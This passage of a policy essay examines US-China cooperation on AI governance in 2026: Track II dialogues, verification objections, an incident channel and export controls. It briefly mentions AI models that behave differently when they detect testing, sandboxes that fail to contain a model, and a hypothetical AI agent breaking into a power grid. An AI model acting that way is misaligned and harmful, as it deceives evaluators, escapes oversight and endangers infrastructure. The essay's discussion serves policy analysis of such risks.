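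However, some of the language had passed from officials to experts. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Bessent, who had spoken of "best practices for AI" just after the May summit, two months before their article appeared. Experts who want officials to listen have good reason to build on what those officials have already said, so when both use similar language, it is easy to conclude wrongly that the experts influenced the officials.

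Both governments also had their own schemes for testing models, so comparing methods was an obvious subject for a dialogue. China's scheme mostly covers political content. The German Marshall Fund calls the American one, set out in Trump's June order, only "nominally" voluntary.

MacCarthy and Schonander themselves name a different turning point, an announcement by Anthropic on 7 April, five weeks before the Beijing summit. The company said that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. That explanation fits Bessent's stated aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. The scientists at the IDAIS meeting in London also turned to misuse by non-state groups in April. Officials and scientists were probably reacting to the same advances in AI, though the officials may have been listening to the scientists.

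Company leaders' influence is another possible explanation. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were both due to attend the state dinner for Xi in September, and Trump has consulted Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about AI. Few researchers have comparable access to a president. Some of the companies' ideas about testing came from safety researchers, who could have influenced the government through the companies. But those researchers did not need a Chinese partner, so their influence would be weak evidence that cooperation between the two countries had an effect.

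Experts may have more influence over what the governments test for. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggested exchanges on how to evaluate loss of control, how to test models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and how to build sandboxes that actually contain a model, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Bessent's speech was much less specific. In Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, Gilad Abiri proposed in late November that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This goes beyond exchanging methods, because a government would have to enforce those requirements.

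### Why cooperation survived without helping much

Yaqi Li argues in China Focus that AI governance research survived the break in official relations because it never depended on them. Foundations could fund it, and universities and independent groups could organise it. Official climate cooperation, by contrast, relied on support from presidents and their envoys, and shrank when they withdrew it. A glossary or risk assessment remains useful even when the two governments aren't talking.

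Li gives three further reasons. Both countries face the same technical risks, so each can use the research at home even if they never coordinate their rules. No established international body assesses AI risks as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science, so researchers have to do this themselves. Former members and affiliates of one Oxford research centre now work at the British government's AI institute, Google DeepMind, Carnegie and Concordia, so researchers know one another and could use another channel if one closed.

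Li's comparison with climate is less fair than it looks, because it compares researchers' cooperation on AI with governments' cooperation on climate. Official AI talks also stopped, for about two years, while climate scientists from both countries continued to work together on the IPCC's reports. Cooperation between researchers may survive political disputes better than cooperation between governments, whatever the subject.

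Li is more persuasive about why the work rarely reaches policymakers. In the United States, charitable foundations pay for the Track II dialogues, while the experts who brief Congress tend to come from security think tanks that focus on staying ahead of China. The two groups share some staff but mostly work separately. Li gives the example of the Brookings glossary, which has no route into NIST's work on standards. In China, by contrast, researchers' closeness to the state gives them influence but makes Americans distrust them.

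This account is hard to reconcile with another claim in the same essay, that the scientists at the IDAIS meetings "are the same individuals who advise their respective governments". Li gives no evidence for this, and it is probably truer of China than of the United States. If so, joint work should affect Chinese policy more than American policy, although the Americans proposed the incident channel.

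Li recommends three remedies:

- **Standards:** people who work with both the Track II dialogues and the national standards bodies, NIST and TC260, could pass on definitions and methods.
- **Jobs:** governments could hire people from the dialogues. Jade Leung, for example, went from the Oxford centre to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of Britain's AI institute.
- **Briefings:** Congress could ask participants what they have learned about Chinese thinking, and treat the dialogues as a source of intelligence.

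The briefings would be the easiest to arrange. They might also appeal to politicians who distrust cooperation, since those who see China as a rival have even more reason to learn what Chinese experts think. But Chinese participants might speak less freely if they knew the Americans would report their remarks to Congress.

Li did not expect the two governments to start talking soon, and wrote that there might be no official framework for AI cooperation while Trump was in office. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue. They assigned it to economic officials, so liaisons at NIST and TC260 would not necessarily have reached the people in charge. Kyle Chan of Brookings said at the October event that a "green light from the top in China" was essential for official talks. Research apparently needs political sponsorship to affect an agreement between governments, though it may survive without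 it.

### Trust, verification and containment

David Sacks, one of Trump's main advisers on AI, rejects any deal that depends on China keeping its word. He argues that the United States could check what the Soviet Union was doing during the Cold War, but would have no way to check whether China had kept a promise to slow AI development. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). On this view, American restraint would let China get ahead.

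This is a strong objection to an agreed slowdown. Research on verification might eventually resolve it, but most of the necessary tools are not ready. The objection matters much less for an exchange of testing methods. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which neither country makes its safety measures depend on the other's. If the Americans learn a better way to test a model, they can use it whether or not China does. They can also test the method themselves, without trusting whoever suggested it.

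The incident channel has some value without verification, but it would have more with it. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese company breaks into an American power grid, and Beijing calls to say it was an accident. The Americans would need logs or other evidence to be confident that this was true, because a government behind a deliberate attack would say the same thing. But the call could still give them a reason to investigate before retaliating.

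Many people in China distrust the talks for a different reason. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in a September essay, Global Times described the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Cai supports talks but says China should not have to accept risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States has written alone.

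American policy gives these critics some support. In the same essay, Amodei argued for both a slowdown and continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants a safety agreement to put "some constraints" on China's AI development but only "modest constraints" on American capabilities. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips again.

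MacCarthy and Schonander propose keeping export controls, China's open-source models and its access to American models out of the talks. McGuire supports strict export controls but agrees that they should stay off the agenda. Excluding them would let the talks continue without settling the larger dispute. But the controls would still give China reason for suspicion, since chips largely determine how powerful its models can become.

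The maritime agreement shows that an arrangement like this can work but can also easily fail. In the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, officers from both militaries held their annual safety talks in Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But in August 2022, China cancelled talks under the same agreement because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. If Beijing treated the AI channel the same way, the channel could close during a crisis, when a misunderstanding about an AI system would be most dangerous.
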